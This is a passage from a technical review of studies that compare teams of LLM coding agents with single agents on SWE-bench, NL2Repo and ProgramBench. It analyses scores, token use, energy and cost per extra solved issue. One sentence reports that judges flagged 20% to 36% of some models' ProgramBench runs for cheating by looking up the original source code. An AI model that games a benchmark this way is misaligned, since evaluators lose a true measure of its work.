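| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 72.5% | 80% |

Teams of the three weakest models scored 15 points higher on average than those models did alone, while teams of the other six scored about 12 points lower, so the overall average change was near zero. Some of this must be luck, because a model that had an unlucky single-agent run will look as if it gained from a team. But luck probably explains only a few points of either effect.

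### How equal the budgets were

Kim and colleagues write that they gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of steps by allowing each team member fewer, but the limits in their appendix don't seem to match. A single agent could take 10 steps per task. A decentralized team could take 27, with three agents each taking three steps in each of three rounds. A centralized team could run for five rounds, which allowed its three subagents up to 45 steps in total, not counting the lead agent's. Averaged over all the benchmarks, single agents actually took 7.2 turns and centralized teams took 27.7, and the gap in tokens was similarly wide.

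The teams therefore had more compute. The stronger models in the table scored lower in teams despite the extra steps, so by PACE's rule coordination wasn't worthwhile for them. The weaker models scored higher in teams, but a single agent might have gained as much from a longer run. Ten steps is very few for SWE-bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 41 steps per attempt in mini-SWE-agent. If the limit of 10 applied to these runs too, GPT-5-nano may have scored 5% mostly because it ran out of steps.

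The independent layout's low score is weak evidence about how well best-of-*k* performs, because the layout's collector joins the agents' outputs instead of selecting one. Joining may be reasonable for a research report, which can include three sets of findings, but resolving an issue requires a single patch.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible because a strong agent leaves few failures for a team to fix, while the team still spends part of its budget on coordination in every task, including those the agent would have solved alone.

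The figure comes from a regression over all 260 combinations, which predicts a system's score from 19 factors and combinations of factors. Two of its terms determine the threshold. The number of agents has a coefficient of 0.040, and the number of agents multiplied by the single agent's score has a coefficient of −0.236. If $P$ is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

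$$0.040-0.236P$$

This falls to zero at $P=0.17$, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45%.

The location of the break-even threshold is very uncertain. The 95% interval on the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it, even if the second coefficient were exact. That coefficient is uncertain too, because the 260 results come from only six benchmarks and results from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other. After a correction for this, the second coefficient is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105).

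Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding because the single agent's score remains a significant predictor after the correction (p = 0.004). But that term has a positive coefficient and doesn't involve the number of agents, so it shows that systems of every kind do better on tasks where a single agent scores well, which is a different claim from saturation.

They also report that the threshold held for 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Their full results show a similar pattern if only the best of the four teams is compared with the single agent. That team beat the single agent in all nine cases where the single agent scored below 45%, but in only one of the nine where the single agent scored 45% or more.

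Comparing the single agent with the best of four teams favors the teams, though. If all five systems were equally good, the single agent would come first only about one time in five. A team would therefore beat it in around seven of the nine low-scoring cases by chance, so winning all nine is weak evidence that teams are better. On Terminal-Bench, the average team beat the single agent in only three of the six low-scoring cases. The high-scoring cases are much stronger evidence, because the single agent came first or tied for first in eight of nine, compared with about two expected by chance.

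The data therefore support half of the rule. Teams of these kinds rarely help a model that already does well alone, but a low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that a team will help. The type of task seems to matter at least as much as the single-agent score. On a set of financial analysis questions, centralized teams scored 63.1% and single agents 34.9%, because agents could research a company's filings, news and operations separately. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, centralized teams scored 28.2% and single agents 56.8%.

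The regression also predicts which layout will do best. It was right for 87% of the combinations that Kim and colleagues left out when fitting it. For all three newer models they tested on a web-browsing benchmark, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid layout would do best.

Newer work supports the part of the rule about strong agents. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports that a single agent scored 76.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and that generic multi-agent methods consistently scored lower on both that benchmark and NL2Repo, which asks for whole repositories. The paper explains that the parts of coding tasks depend on each other more than the parts of research tasks do. SAIGE, a method that delegates work more selectively, roughly matched the single agent on both benchmarks and used fewer tokens than the other teams.

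### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also examined the results tables of nine published studies, which contain 516 team configurations. The teams trailed a single pass by 3.2 points on average. When the single agent could draw several answers or had a matched budget, the teams trailed by 4.2 points and scored no higher in 74% of the 474 comparisons. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single pass and the study also reported a baseline with several answers. The team did not beat that baseline in 53 of them.

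Only three rows of the audit concern software-engineering benchmarks. They come from the experiment by Kim and colleagues and from *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The second study tested general-purpose multi-agent frameworks on five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Lite.

| Original study | Benchmark | Comparisons | Single agent | Teams | Difference |
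|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 9 | 52.2% | 50.6% | −1.7 points |
| Kim and colleagues | Terminal-Bench | 9 | 34.4% | 27.8% | −6.7 points |
| Jwalapuram and colleagues | SWE-bench Lite | 17 | 31.0% | 24.6% | −6.4 points |

The first two rows repeat only Kim and colleagues' results for the centralized layout, so they add no new evidence. Counting PACE as separate confirmation would count the same 20 issues twice.

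The new SWE-bench Lite row looks worse for teams. They beat the single pass in two of 17 comparisons, although the typical team cost 7.6 times as much. The comparison with a baseline that draws five answers is close to equal-budget, and there the teams scored 11.1 points lower at 0.9 times the cost.

However, the comparison favors the baselines. Jwalapuram and colleagues report the best score observed for each baseline but average the team score over all the frameworks. The best of several noisy scores is higher than a typical one, so the true gap is probably smaller. It is also unclear how a majority vote works when the answers are patches. The team score of 24.6% on SWE-bench Lite is below those of the best teams built for repairing code, such as CodeR, which scored 28.33% with GPT-4 two years earlier. The result is therefore better evidence about general-purpose frameworks than about such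 specialized teams.

The overall averages also depend on which studies the audit includes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi picked the first five without a search procedure and describes six of the nine as skeptical audits, which are more likely to report negative results. One study of debate contributes 180 of the 516 configurations. Adding two hypothetical studies with moderately positive results would make the pooled deficit statistically insignificant. The audit therefore can't show how often teams work in general, but it does show convincingly that a single pass is too weak a baseline, since repeated answers raised the single agent's score in all five studies that tested both a single pass and repeated answers.

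The two studies that matched a resource, Kim and colleagues and Tran and Kiela, have the smallest gap, 1.2 points. The one study with a positive average compared teams against a ten-answer vote at roughly similar compute and found that the teams led by two points, but it contributes only two comparisons.

### Short coding problems

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, found a case where teams did better than a single agent on code. They rebuilt six published multi-agent workflows in a shared framework, BenchAgent, and compared them with the framework's single agent on ten benchmarks. Every system ran on GPT-4.1 and answered the same 3,302 questions in each of three runs. Two of the benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, test the writing of short Python functions.

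| System | All ten benchmarks | Tokens per question | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,713 | 85.0% | 68.5% |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,037 | 81.2% | 72.2% |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,023 | 85.5% | 76.2% |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 32,987 | 94.7% | 72.9% |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,654 | 88.8% | 75.1% |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,725 | 88.0% | 74.5% |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,635 | 61.1% | 73.8% |

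Five of the six teams scored lower overall than the single agent in every run. But all six beat it on MBPP, by 3.7 to 7.6 points, and four beat it on HumanEval. The MBPP gains are much larger than the variation between runs, so they are probably real for these systems.

The experiment matched steps only within each run of the underlying agent, and a workflow could start that agent any number of times, so the token totals differ widely. Under PACE's rule, LLM-Debate and ChatEval gained nothing from coordination overall, because they used more tokens than the single agent and scored lower. The rule leaves the other four undecided. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen scored lower but used at most half the tokens, while EvoAgent scored three points higher but used 27% more. The token counts in the table are averages over all ten benchmarks, so they don't show how many tokens the gains on MBPP took.

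A short function is a favorable case for a team because the whole problem fits in the prompt, so passing it between agents loses nothing. A second agent can also check the function by running it. On a SWE-bench issue, much of what an agent learns comes from searching the repository, and a handover can lose that information. Even on short functions, though, the evidence is mixed. In PACE's audit, teams in the debate study with 180 configurations scored 4.8 points below a single pass on HumanEval and 8.2 below on MBPP. The studies used different models, workflows and tools, and it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement.

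One team in BenchAgent, Jarvis, beat the single agent while using fewer tokens. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web searches and reading files, Jarvis scored 46.7% with about 332,000 tokens per task, and the single agent scored 37.6% with about 460,000. Under PACE's rule, this counts as a gain over that particular agent, but the 15-task lead comes from one run, so the result needs repeating. Jarvis was also seven points behind the single agent on the ten-benchmark average, so the same team can do better or worse than one agent depending on the task.

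### When communication pays off

Contrary to most of these studies, *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (September 2026) finds that agents that communicate beat agents that work independently when compute is ample and progress is measurable. The optimization tasks of Wang, Chen and colleagues meet both conditions, and teams that shared notes usually outscored separate agents on them.

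Issue repair can meet the first condition if a developer is willing to pay. Separate attempts soon stop adding much, so any money left over might as well go to communication between agents. But when Kim, Yang and colleagues tried shared notes with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the notes added only about two points over selection alone.

The second condition is harder to meet, because without the hidden tests an agent can't reliably tell which of the others' ideas are worth copying. Agents can write their own tests when the issue describes the bug precisely, but so can a single agent, and it tends to fix easily tested bugs without help. On the remaining issues, the difficulty is often working out the correct behavior, and other agents reading the same issue may do no better.

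Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes a related point about information. If every agent starts with the same evidence and has no outside source of feedback, talking can't add any information about the answer, although it can still help agents reason better about what they have. PACE lists three situations in which a team might gain more than this:

- the agents hold different pieces of evidence
- an outside check accepts correct changes and rejects wrong ones
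- the agents run on different models that make different mistakes

Issue repair allows the second and third, but neither requires a team that communicates. A single agent can run the test suite, and a selector can choose among separate attempts by different models. The first is the best argument for subagents in a very large repository, where one agent can't read everything and each subagent can learn something the others don't know.

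In one PACE experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B each saw part of the evidence needed to choose among four candidates, and the evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong one. Debate scored 18.2%, compared with 1.0% for a vote among 30 separate answers that used about the same compute. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. A single call that included all the evidence scored 92.5% with 777 tokens, about 3% of what the debate used. Most SWE-bench issues need a fix of only a few lines in one place, so a single agent can probably gather everything it needs.

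## Measurements of token use and cost

An agent that gathers everything it needs in one history has to reread that history on every turn. Splitting the work among several agents can reduce this rereading, but can also increase it if the agents look up the same things.

### Why an agent's bill is mostly input

Suppose an agent's first prompt has $B$ tokens and each turn adds $d$ tokens of model output and tool results to the history. On turn $t$ the model reads $B+(t-1)d$ tokens, so over $T$ turns it reads

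$$TB+\frac{d\,T(T-1)}{2}$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns, so doubling the length of a long run almost quadruples the number of tokens read. With a 5,000-token prompt and 2,000 new tokens per turn, the model reads 3.84 million tokens over 60 turns. *AgentStop* (2026) reports runs of about this length, in which a small open model in mini-SWE-agent takes 50 to 60 calls on a SWE-bench issue.

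If the work splits cleanly between two agents that take 30 turns each, they read only 2.04 million tokens in total, because neither agent's context includes the other's history. In practice, the second agent has to learn what the first one found, and it may reread the same files. If this extra work lengthens both runs to 50 turns, the two agents read 5.4 million tokens, 41% more than the single agent. They read fewer tokens than the single agent only if each run stays below about 42 turns.

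Cached input pricing changes the total cost substantially but has little effect on the comparison. The table uses assumed prices of $3 per million tokens for new input and $0.30 for cached input, and excludes output costs.

| Setup | Total input | New input | Bill without caching | Bill with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 60 turns | 3.84 million | 123,000 | $11.52 | $1.48 |
| Two agents, 30 turns each | 2.04 million | 126,000 | $6.12 | $0.95 |
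| Two agents, 50 turns each | 5.40 million | 206,000 | $16.20 | $2.18 |

Caching makes splitting slightly less attractive. The clean split saves 36% instead of 47%, and the messy one costs 47% more instead of 41% more. Caching makes rereading cheap, but text is still billed at full price the first time each agent loads it, and a team that duplicates work loads more text. Cached text also expires, so if a lead agent waits a long time for a subagent, its own history may be billed at full price again.

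Measurements of real agents look much like the example. In *FlowPlan*, Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 158 issues from SWE-bench Pro. It used 3.7 million tokens per issue, of which 98% were cache reads and only about 17,000 were written by the model. On one issue from Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, the agent made 50 model calls and used 2.70 million tokens. FlowPlan, which has the agent plan and check its edit on a map of the function's structure, fixed the same issue with 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens.

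Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands harness. In their detailed cost analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads made up the largest share of both tokens and dollars in every phase of the work, even though an output token costs far more than a cached one. The cost of a turn jumped when the agent added new text to its context, for example by opening a file or running tests.

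Bai and colleagues also found that, on average, the most expensive of the four runs on an issue cost about twice as much as the cheapest. If a team costs twice as much as a single agent on one issue, the difference could therefore be within the single agent's normal variation. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off. The expensive runs tended to view and edit the same files repeatedly.

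### How much teams add

The most widely quoted figures on coordination overhead come from Kim and colleagues, who define overhead as $(T_{\text{team}}-T_{\text{single}})/T_{\text{single}}$, where $T$ is the number of turns.

| Layout | Average turns per task | Overhead | Approximate tokens, single agent = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 1.3 |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% | 2.9 |
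| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% | 3.1 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 4.8 |

Kim and colleagues also describe these overheads as token budgets, but the percentages follow exactly from the turn counts. The last column gives a rough estimate of the token overhead, calculated by dividing each layout's success rate by its published number of successes per 1,000 tokens. The published numbers can't be right in absolute terms, since 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens would mean one solved task for every 15 tokens, but the ratios between layouts may still be useful. Based on those ratios, teams seem to use somewhat fewer extra tokens than extra turns.

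Kim and colleagues also use the same averages for all six of their benchmarks, so the figures are not specific to issue repair, where these teams scored no better than the single agent.

Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the turn counts, $T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$, where $n$ is the number of agents. It predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, 22 times as many as for one agent, but this is a long extrapolation from teams of at most four. Three agents took 11.4 turns when they worked independently and 26.1 when they debated, so how agents work together seems to matter as much as how many there are.

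*Tokenomics* (Salim, Latendresse and colleagues, 2026) examines how a team of agents uses tokens, based on logs of every model call that ChatDev made. ChatDev is a framework in which agents play roles in a software company and work through a fixed series of conversations. It ran on GPT-5 and wrote 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a Fibonacci number generator to a chess game.

| Stage | Share of all tokens | Input as a share of the stage's tokens |
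|---|---|---|
| Code review | 59.4% | 51.4% |
| Documentation | 20.1% | 80.2% |
| Coding | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Code completion | 5.4% | 47.7% |
| Testing | 4.1% | 60.8% |
| Design | 2.4% | 60.4% |

Code completion ran in only six of the tasks and testing in twelve, so their average shares count the other tasks as zero. Code review has the largest share because the programmer and reviewer pass the whole program back and forth, even for small changes.

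Overall, input made up 53.9% of the tokens, visible output 24.4% and reasoning 21.6%. Salim and colleagues interpret the input share as evidence of a "communication tax" on teams. That is doubtful, since they had no single-agent run for comparison, and input made up more than 99% of the tokens in the single-agent Claude Code runs described above. ChatDev's input share is probably lower because it was writing new programs and had no existing repository to search.

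Single agents also use many of their tokens to check their work. Sepidband and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the single agent's tokens on SWE-bench Pro came after its first substantive edit, as it reread files, inspected its changes and reran tests.

### A split that saved money

Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Edit* that splitting the work between agents raised the score and lowered the cost. Their main agent runs on GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and never opens files itself. To read code, it sends a file path and a question to a "viewer," which returns only the relevant lines. To change code, it describes the edit in ordinary language, and an "editor" writes the exact replacement. Both helpers run on the cheaper GPT-5-mini. On the Django username bug, the main agent might ask the viewer where the file sets the username pattern, then tell the editor to change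 the ending of both patterns.

They tested each part on all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified and averaged three runs.

| Setup | Resolved | Cost of a 500-issue run |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 69.9% | $243.70 |
| With the viewer only | 70.3% | $225.00 |
| With the editor only | 71.3% | $268.30 |
| With both (SWE-Edit) | 72.0% | $200.10 |

The full system gained 2.1 percentage points and cost 17.9% less. The viewer saves money because the lines it leaves out never enter the main agent's history, so the main agent doesn't reread them. The editor avoids failed edits, which happen when a model doesn't reproduce the original text exactly. With the editor alone, the main agent looked at more files before each change, which raised the cost. The viewer made those extra views inexpensive. Together they cut the main agent's uncached input by 34.5%.

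Part of the saving probably comes from the cheaper model. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the editor, the editor's cost rose from $5.40 to $31.20. If the viewer's cost rose by the same factor, the whole system would cost about $300 per run, more than the single agent. But they also report that using GPT-5 as the viewer, without the editor, left the total at about $225. It isn't clear how both results can be correct.

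The score gain is 10 or 11 issues. It was stable over the three runs, but a 2-point difference usually requires about nine. In smaller tests on 100 issues each, with three other main models, the gains were 1.6 to 4.1 points.

The viewer and the editor in SWE-Edit also hardly count as agents, since each receives one file and one request and returns one answer, without a loop or tools of its own. SWE-Edit is therefore good evidence for keeping irrelevant text out of an agent's history, but weaker evidence for having multiple agents work together.

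### Tokens, dollars, time and energy

A team of agents can improve on one measure of cost and do worse on another, as in Sepidband and colleagues' tests of SHERLOC, an earlier method in which one agent finds the faulty code and passes its findings to a second agent that repairs it. They rebuilt SHERLOC in Claude Code and compared it with a single agent on the same issues, with one run each. The cost column below is estimated from their token counts, using the price ratios from the earlier example and pricing output at five times new input.

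| Benchmark and model | Single agent | With a separate locator | Change in tokens | Estimated change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 48.1% | −7% | +9% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 58.2% | −10% | +14% |
| Verified, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.0% | 60.1% | −15% | +3% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 73.9% | −11% | +14% |

The pair of agents used fewer tokens in all four cases but would have cost more in each. Because it started a second history, the pair loaded roughly twice as much new text at full price, which outweighed its savings on cheaper cached text. The gap would be wider with providers that charge extra to store text in the cache. None of the differences in score were statistically significant.

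Energy use can diverge even further from token counts. *Long Live the Librarian!* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured the electricity that GPUs used while agents worked on SWE-bench Verified. It compared a single agent with two teams, HyperAgent and BOAD, in which a lead agent sends work to subagents. All three ran on two open models from the Qwen3.6 family. The table shows each team's use relative to the single agent's, with dollar costs estimated as before.

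| Team and base model | Tokens | Estimated dollars | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAgent, 35B model | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| BOAD, 35B model | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| HyperAgent, 27B model | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| BOAD, 27B model | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

By splitting the work among agents, HyperAgent reduced the total amount of text that the models read, but it still used more than twice as much energy because its agents wrote two to three times as many tokens. Output takes more energy per token because processors generate output one token at a time, whereas they can process input in bulk and reuse earlier computation for cached text. For the 27B model, Cho and colleagues estimate 3,512 millijoules per output token, 34 per new input token and 2 per cached input token.

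Much of the extra writing was repetition. A subagent that finds relevant code often quotes or paraphrases it in its report to the lead agent, and a later subagent may look up and copy the same lines again. Cho and colleagues replaced the code-search subagent with one that remembers its earlier searches and reports only file names and line numbers. This cut energy use by 11 to 30% without a clear change in the score. On SWE-bench Verified, both teams still used more energy than the single agent. The energy comparison doesn't list the single agent's score, so it doesn't show whether the teams solved more issues by using more energy.

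Tripathy, Harshit and Vaidhyanathan (2025), in *SWEnergy*, also found that energy use correlated strongly with output tokens (0.88) and running time (0.89). The four harnesses they tested ran on models so small that almost no issues were solved. OpenHands used the least energy but solved no issues, so low energy use can mean that a system gave up early. The amounts of energy are modest but noticeable on a laptop. *AgentStop* estimates that one failed run can use 3% of a 100-watt-hour battery.

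The broadest energy comparison, *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026), covers other kinds of software work. It tested six open models on three kinds of hardware and five tasks, including writing code, spotting security flaws and analyzing logs. The multi-agent setups used 6.36 times as much energy as a single query and took 6.07 times as long. The single query was the most accurate on average in four of the five tasks, and the multi-agent setups were the most accurate at detecting security flaws.

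Astekin and colleagues then found 66 setups that no other setup could beat on one measure without doing worse on another. Of these, 36 were single queries and only one was a team of more than two agents. The single-query baseline makes teams look especially expensive, since a single query doesn't run tools in a loop as a coding agent does. None of the tasks involved repairing an issue in a large repository, where a single query would probably do badly.

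Teams can still save time if their members work simultaneously. *AgentStop* reports 8 to 10 minutes for a run of 50 to 60 calls, or about 10 seconds per call. At that speed, the single agent in the worked example needs 10 minutes for its 60 turns. Two agents that take 50 turns each in parallel finish in just over 8 minutes, although they read 41% more tokens. But if the second agent must wait for the first one's findings, the pair needs almost 17 minutes. Finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix mostly have to happen in that order, so a team has few chances to save time on a typical SWE-bench issue.

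### The cost of one more solved issue

Dividing a system's total cost by the number of issues it solves gives an average, which hides what the team itself adds. A more useful figure for deciding whether to use a team is the cost per extra solved issue. If $C$ is the total cost of a benchmark run and $N$ is the number of issues solved, it is

$$\frac{C_{\text{team}}-C_{\text{single}}}{N_{\text{team}}-N_{\text{single}}}$$

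The formula applies only when the team solves more issues and costs more. A team that solves more at a lower cost, as SWE-Edit does, is better on both measures. When iCAT-AGENT's developers forced the explorer to run on clearly described issues from Verified, the team solved fewer issues and cost more, so there were no additional solved issues to divide the extra cost by.

The table applies the formula to the SWE-bench studies that publish enough figures, including several from earlier sections.

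| Comparison | Extra issues solved | Extra cost of the run | Cost per extra issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCAT-AGENT and mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5-mini | 42 of 500 | $10 | $0.24 |
| iCAT-AGENT and mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 18 of 500 | $5 | $0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without advisers | 10 of 500 | $20 | $2.00 |
| GPT-5 with and without SWE-Edit's editor | 7 of 500 | $25 | $3.51 |
| CodeR and SWE-agent, GPT-4 | 31 of 300 | $174 | $5.61 |
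| CodeMonkeys and one of its attempts | 58 of 500 | about $1,750 | about $30 |

The extra issues usually cost more than the average one. The single GPT-5 agent in the SWE-Edit study spent about $0.70 per solved issue, and each additional issue solved with the editor cost five times as much. The high figure for CodeMonkeys, a best-of-*k* system, suggests that repeated attempts can be an expensive way to raise a score. But CodeMonkeys ran on an older model at older prices, so the rows can't be used to rank methods. The other rows also include differences in tools, which could have helped a single agent for less money.

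These ratios are very sensitive to noise because both terms are small differences between large numbers. iCAT-AGENT's reported costs are rounded to the nearest cent per issue, so the extra cost of the MiniMax run could be anywhere from almost nothing to $10. The gain of 18 issues has a standard error of about 7.5, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 33. At an extra cost of $5, that range alone puts the cost per extra issue between $0.15 and $1.67. For Haiku with advisers, the gain could easily be due to chance, in which case the extra $20 did not improve performance.

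The cost per extra solved issue also rises as single agents improve. Suppose a team always costs twice as much as a single agent and fails on half as many issues. If the single agent costs $c$ per issue and resolves a share $p$ of them, each extra solved issue costs $2c/(1-p)$. At $0.04 per issue, that is $0.27 when the single agent resolves 70% of issues and $2.67 when it resolves 97%.

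## Experiments on building whole programs

Most SWE-bench fixes are too small to divide among a team of agents. Whole programs should suit teams much better, because several agents could work on the commands, file formats and error messages at once. In several experiments on building whole programs in late 2025 and 2026, teams usually scored somewhat higher than single agents but cost roughly two to seven times as much. A single agent could often get part of the gain at lower cost.

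### Why bug fixes are a poor test of teamwork

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) point out in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* that parallel agents suit tasks whose results are easy to check and whose parts don't have to fit together, such as searching for information. Building a program has neither property, because the agent can't see the tests that will grade its work and the modules depend on each other, though it involves enough code to split among several agents. Companies have described large programs that agent teams wrote, including a 100,000-line C compiler, but without comparing them with one agent's work.

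Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared small and large tasks directly in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*. They ran three coding tools, each with one base model (GPT-5.4 in Codex, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and Kimi K3 in Kimi Code), on 354 tasks, once with subagents switched on and once with them off. The table shows how many percentage points subagents added to the average share of tests passed.

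| Benchmark | Task | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix one issue | −0.6 | −11.9 | −15.3 | −9.3 |
| RepoZero | Rewrite code in another language | −0.3 | −23.4 | −1.2 | −8.3 |
| NL2Repo | Build a Python library | +2.6 | +3.8 | −6.6 | 0.0 |
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a program | +4.8 | −1.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| LoopsBench | Develop software over many dependent steps | +6.0 | +2.9 | +4.1 | +4.3 |

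On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code resolved 59 of 100 issues with subagents and 83 without them. LoopsBench, which has the largest tasks, is the only benchmark on which all three tools scored higher with subagents. This trend supports the idea that teams need large tasks to be useful, but each setup ran only once per task. On ProgramBench, Claude Code and Kimi Code passed less than 2% of the tests with or without subagents. Their runs averaged about 40 minutes, so they probably ran out of time before they had a working program. Across all tasks, runs with subagents used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens as single-agent runs, depending on the tool, and took longer on average.

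### Two benchmarks that start from nothing

Most of the detailed evidence comes from two of these benchmarks, NL2Repo and ProgramBench. Each of NL2Repo's 104 tasks is to rebuild a real Python library of 300 to 120,000 lines. According to *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), annotators studied each library and wrote a requirements document covering the functions that the library's tests call. The agent starts with an empty folder and this document, which averages about 18,800 tokens. Its score is the share of the library's own tests that its version passes.

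The best agents scored about 40% when the benchmark came out in December 2025, partly because they tended to declare the work finished too early. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists higher scores, 75.3 for Claude Opus 5 and 56.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These still leave a team of agents far more room to improve than SWE-bench Verified does.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can recreate an existing program. Its 200 open-source programs range from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter, with a median of 8,635 lines of code. The agent receives the documentation and a compiled version of the program, which it can run but not read, and writes its own source code in any language. Another agent created the hidden tests by running the original program on many inputs and recording its behavior. The median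 task has 770 tests.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues tested nine models, and none rebuilt any program perfectly. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs. Models tended to put all of a program's code in one large file. The benchmark gives agents no internet access because, in a trial with access, judges flagged 20% to 36% of the runs by the three stronger models for cheating, mostly for looking up the original source code.

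The most important difference between the two benchmarks is that only ProgramBench provides a compiled program, which Lyu and colleagues call the reference program. An agent can run this program and its own on the same input and compare the results, while on NL2Repo it can only check its work against the written requirements.

### Codex with and without subagents

Lyu and colleagues drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ten at each difficulty level, and ran them in Codex. The single agent could not start subagents. In the team version, one extra sentence in its instructions let the lead agent delegate parts of the task and decide how many subagents to use and how to divide the work. Both versions worked for up to four hours or until they declared the task complete. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the lead agent always delegated, typically to seven to ten subagents.

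| Benchmark | Base model | Single agent | Team | Cost per task, single agent and team | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 and $11.56 | 3.8 |
| ProgramBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 and $18.32 | 3.2 |
| ProgramBench | GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 and $5.52 | 3.1 |
| ProgramBench | GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 and $14.30 | 2.6 |

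The percentages are the average share of hidden tests passed. Lyu and colleagues priced all three models at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, so the cost differences between models reflect token use, not actual spending.

The team scored higher in every row, by 1 to 5 points, but the gains are small compared with the noise. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, the team's gain changed sign on 10 of the 30 tasks. On NL2Repo, the 95% interval for the gain runs from −3.3 to +8.4 points. With GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.5 of the 4.7 points come from one task, on which the single agent scored 13.0% and the team 87.7%.

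Using a team probably still raises scores slightly. Averaged over two runs of each setup with GPT-5.6 Sol, the team scored higher on 22 of the 30 ProgramBench tasks and lower on 8. If the two setups were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

The team had no advantage at equal cost. After spending $3 on a ProgramBench task, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent had a program that passed 67.6% of the tests on average. The team's program passed none after the same spending, because the tests run the whole program and the lead agent had not yet written the file that joins its parts. The single agent stayed ahead at every budget up to about $23, four times its own average cost. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the team, which might have worked differently if it had known it had only $3. It is also unfair to the single agent, which stopped on its own after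 spending $5.69 on average and left the rest of the team's budget unused.

The team saved time on NL2Repo, finishing in 19 minutes on average, while the single agent took 27. After five minutes, the team had passed 47.2% of the tests, compared with 16.9% for the single agent. NL2Repo tests each module separately, so modules built in parallel can pass their tests before the whole program is finished. On ProgramBench, both setups took about 40 minutes.

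When its subagents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, the team scored 65.3% on NL2Repo and 74.0% on ProgramBench. Both scores were lower than the single agent's, and the team still cost more.

A smaller test in Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 gave similar results. On ten ProgramBench tasks, the team scored 95.5% and the single agent 90.7%, but the team cost 3.1 times as much. On ten NL2Repo tasks, the team scored 90.5% and the single agent 94.4%, with most of the gap due to one task.

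### Agents that stop checking too early

In the 30 ProgramBench runs by the GPT-5.6 Sol teams in the table, the lead agents started 331 subagents, only two of which wrote any of the program's source code. The others studied how the reference program behaved while the lead agent wrote the program. The teams' gain might therefore come from extra checking, which a single agent could also do.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on 16 of ProgramBench's hard tasks, where they expected a larger gain. One of them, atlas, is a tool for managing the structure of databases. The single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped when its version passed only 47% of the hidden tests, while the team reached 77%. A single agent reached 75% when instructed to run every command and option of the reference program and record the exact output before writing any code, then check each recorded behavior before finishing. The average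 costs were $2.20 for the single agent, $31.00 for the team and $3.80 for the agent with the extra instruction. Each additional percentage point on atlas therefore cost about $1 with the team and about 6 cents with the instruction.

Lyu and colleagues read the end of 17 single-agent runs on seven of the tasks. In every run, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed, although many hidden tests still failed. On skeema, a database tool, the agent's tests never connected to a working database. On gittype, a typing game, the agent merged ordinary output and error messages before comparing the two programs, so it didn't notice that its version sent error messages to the wrong place.

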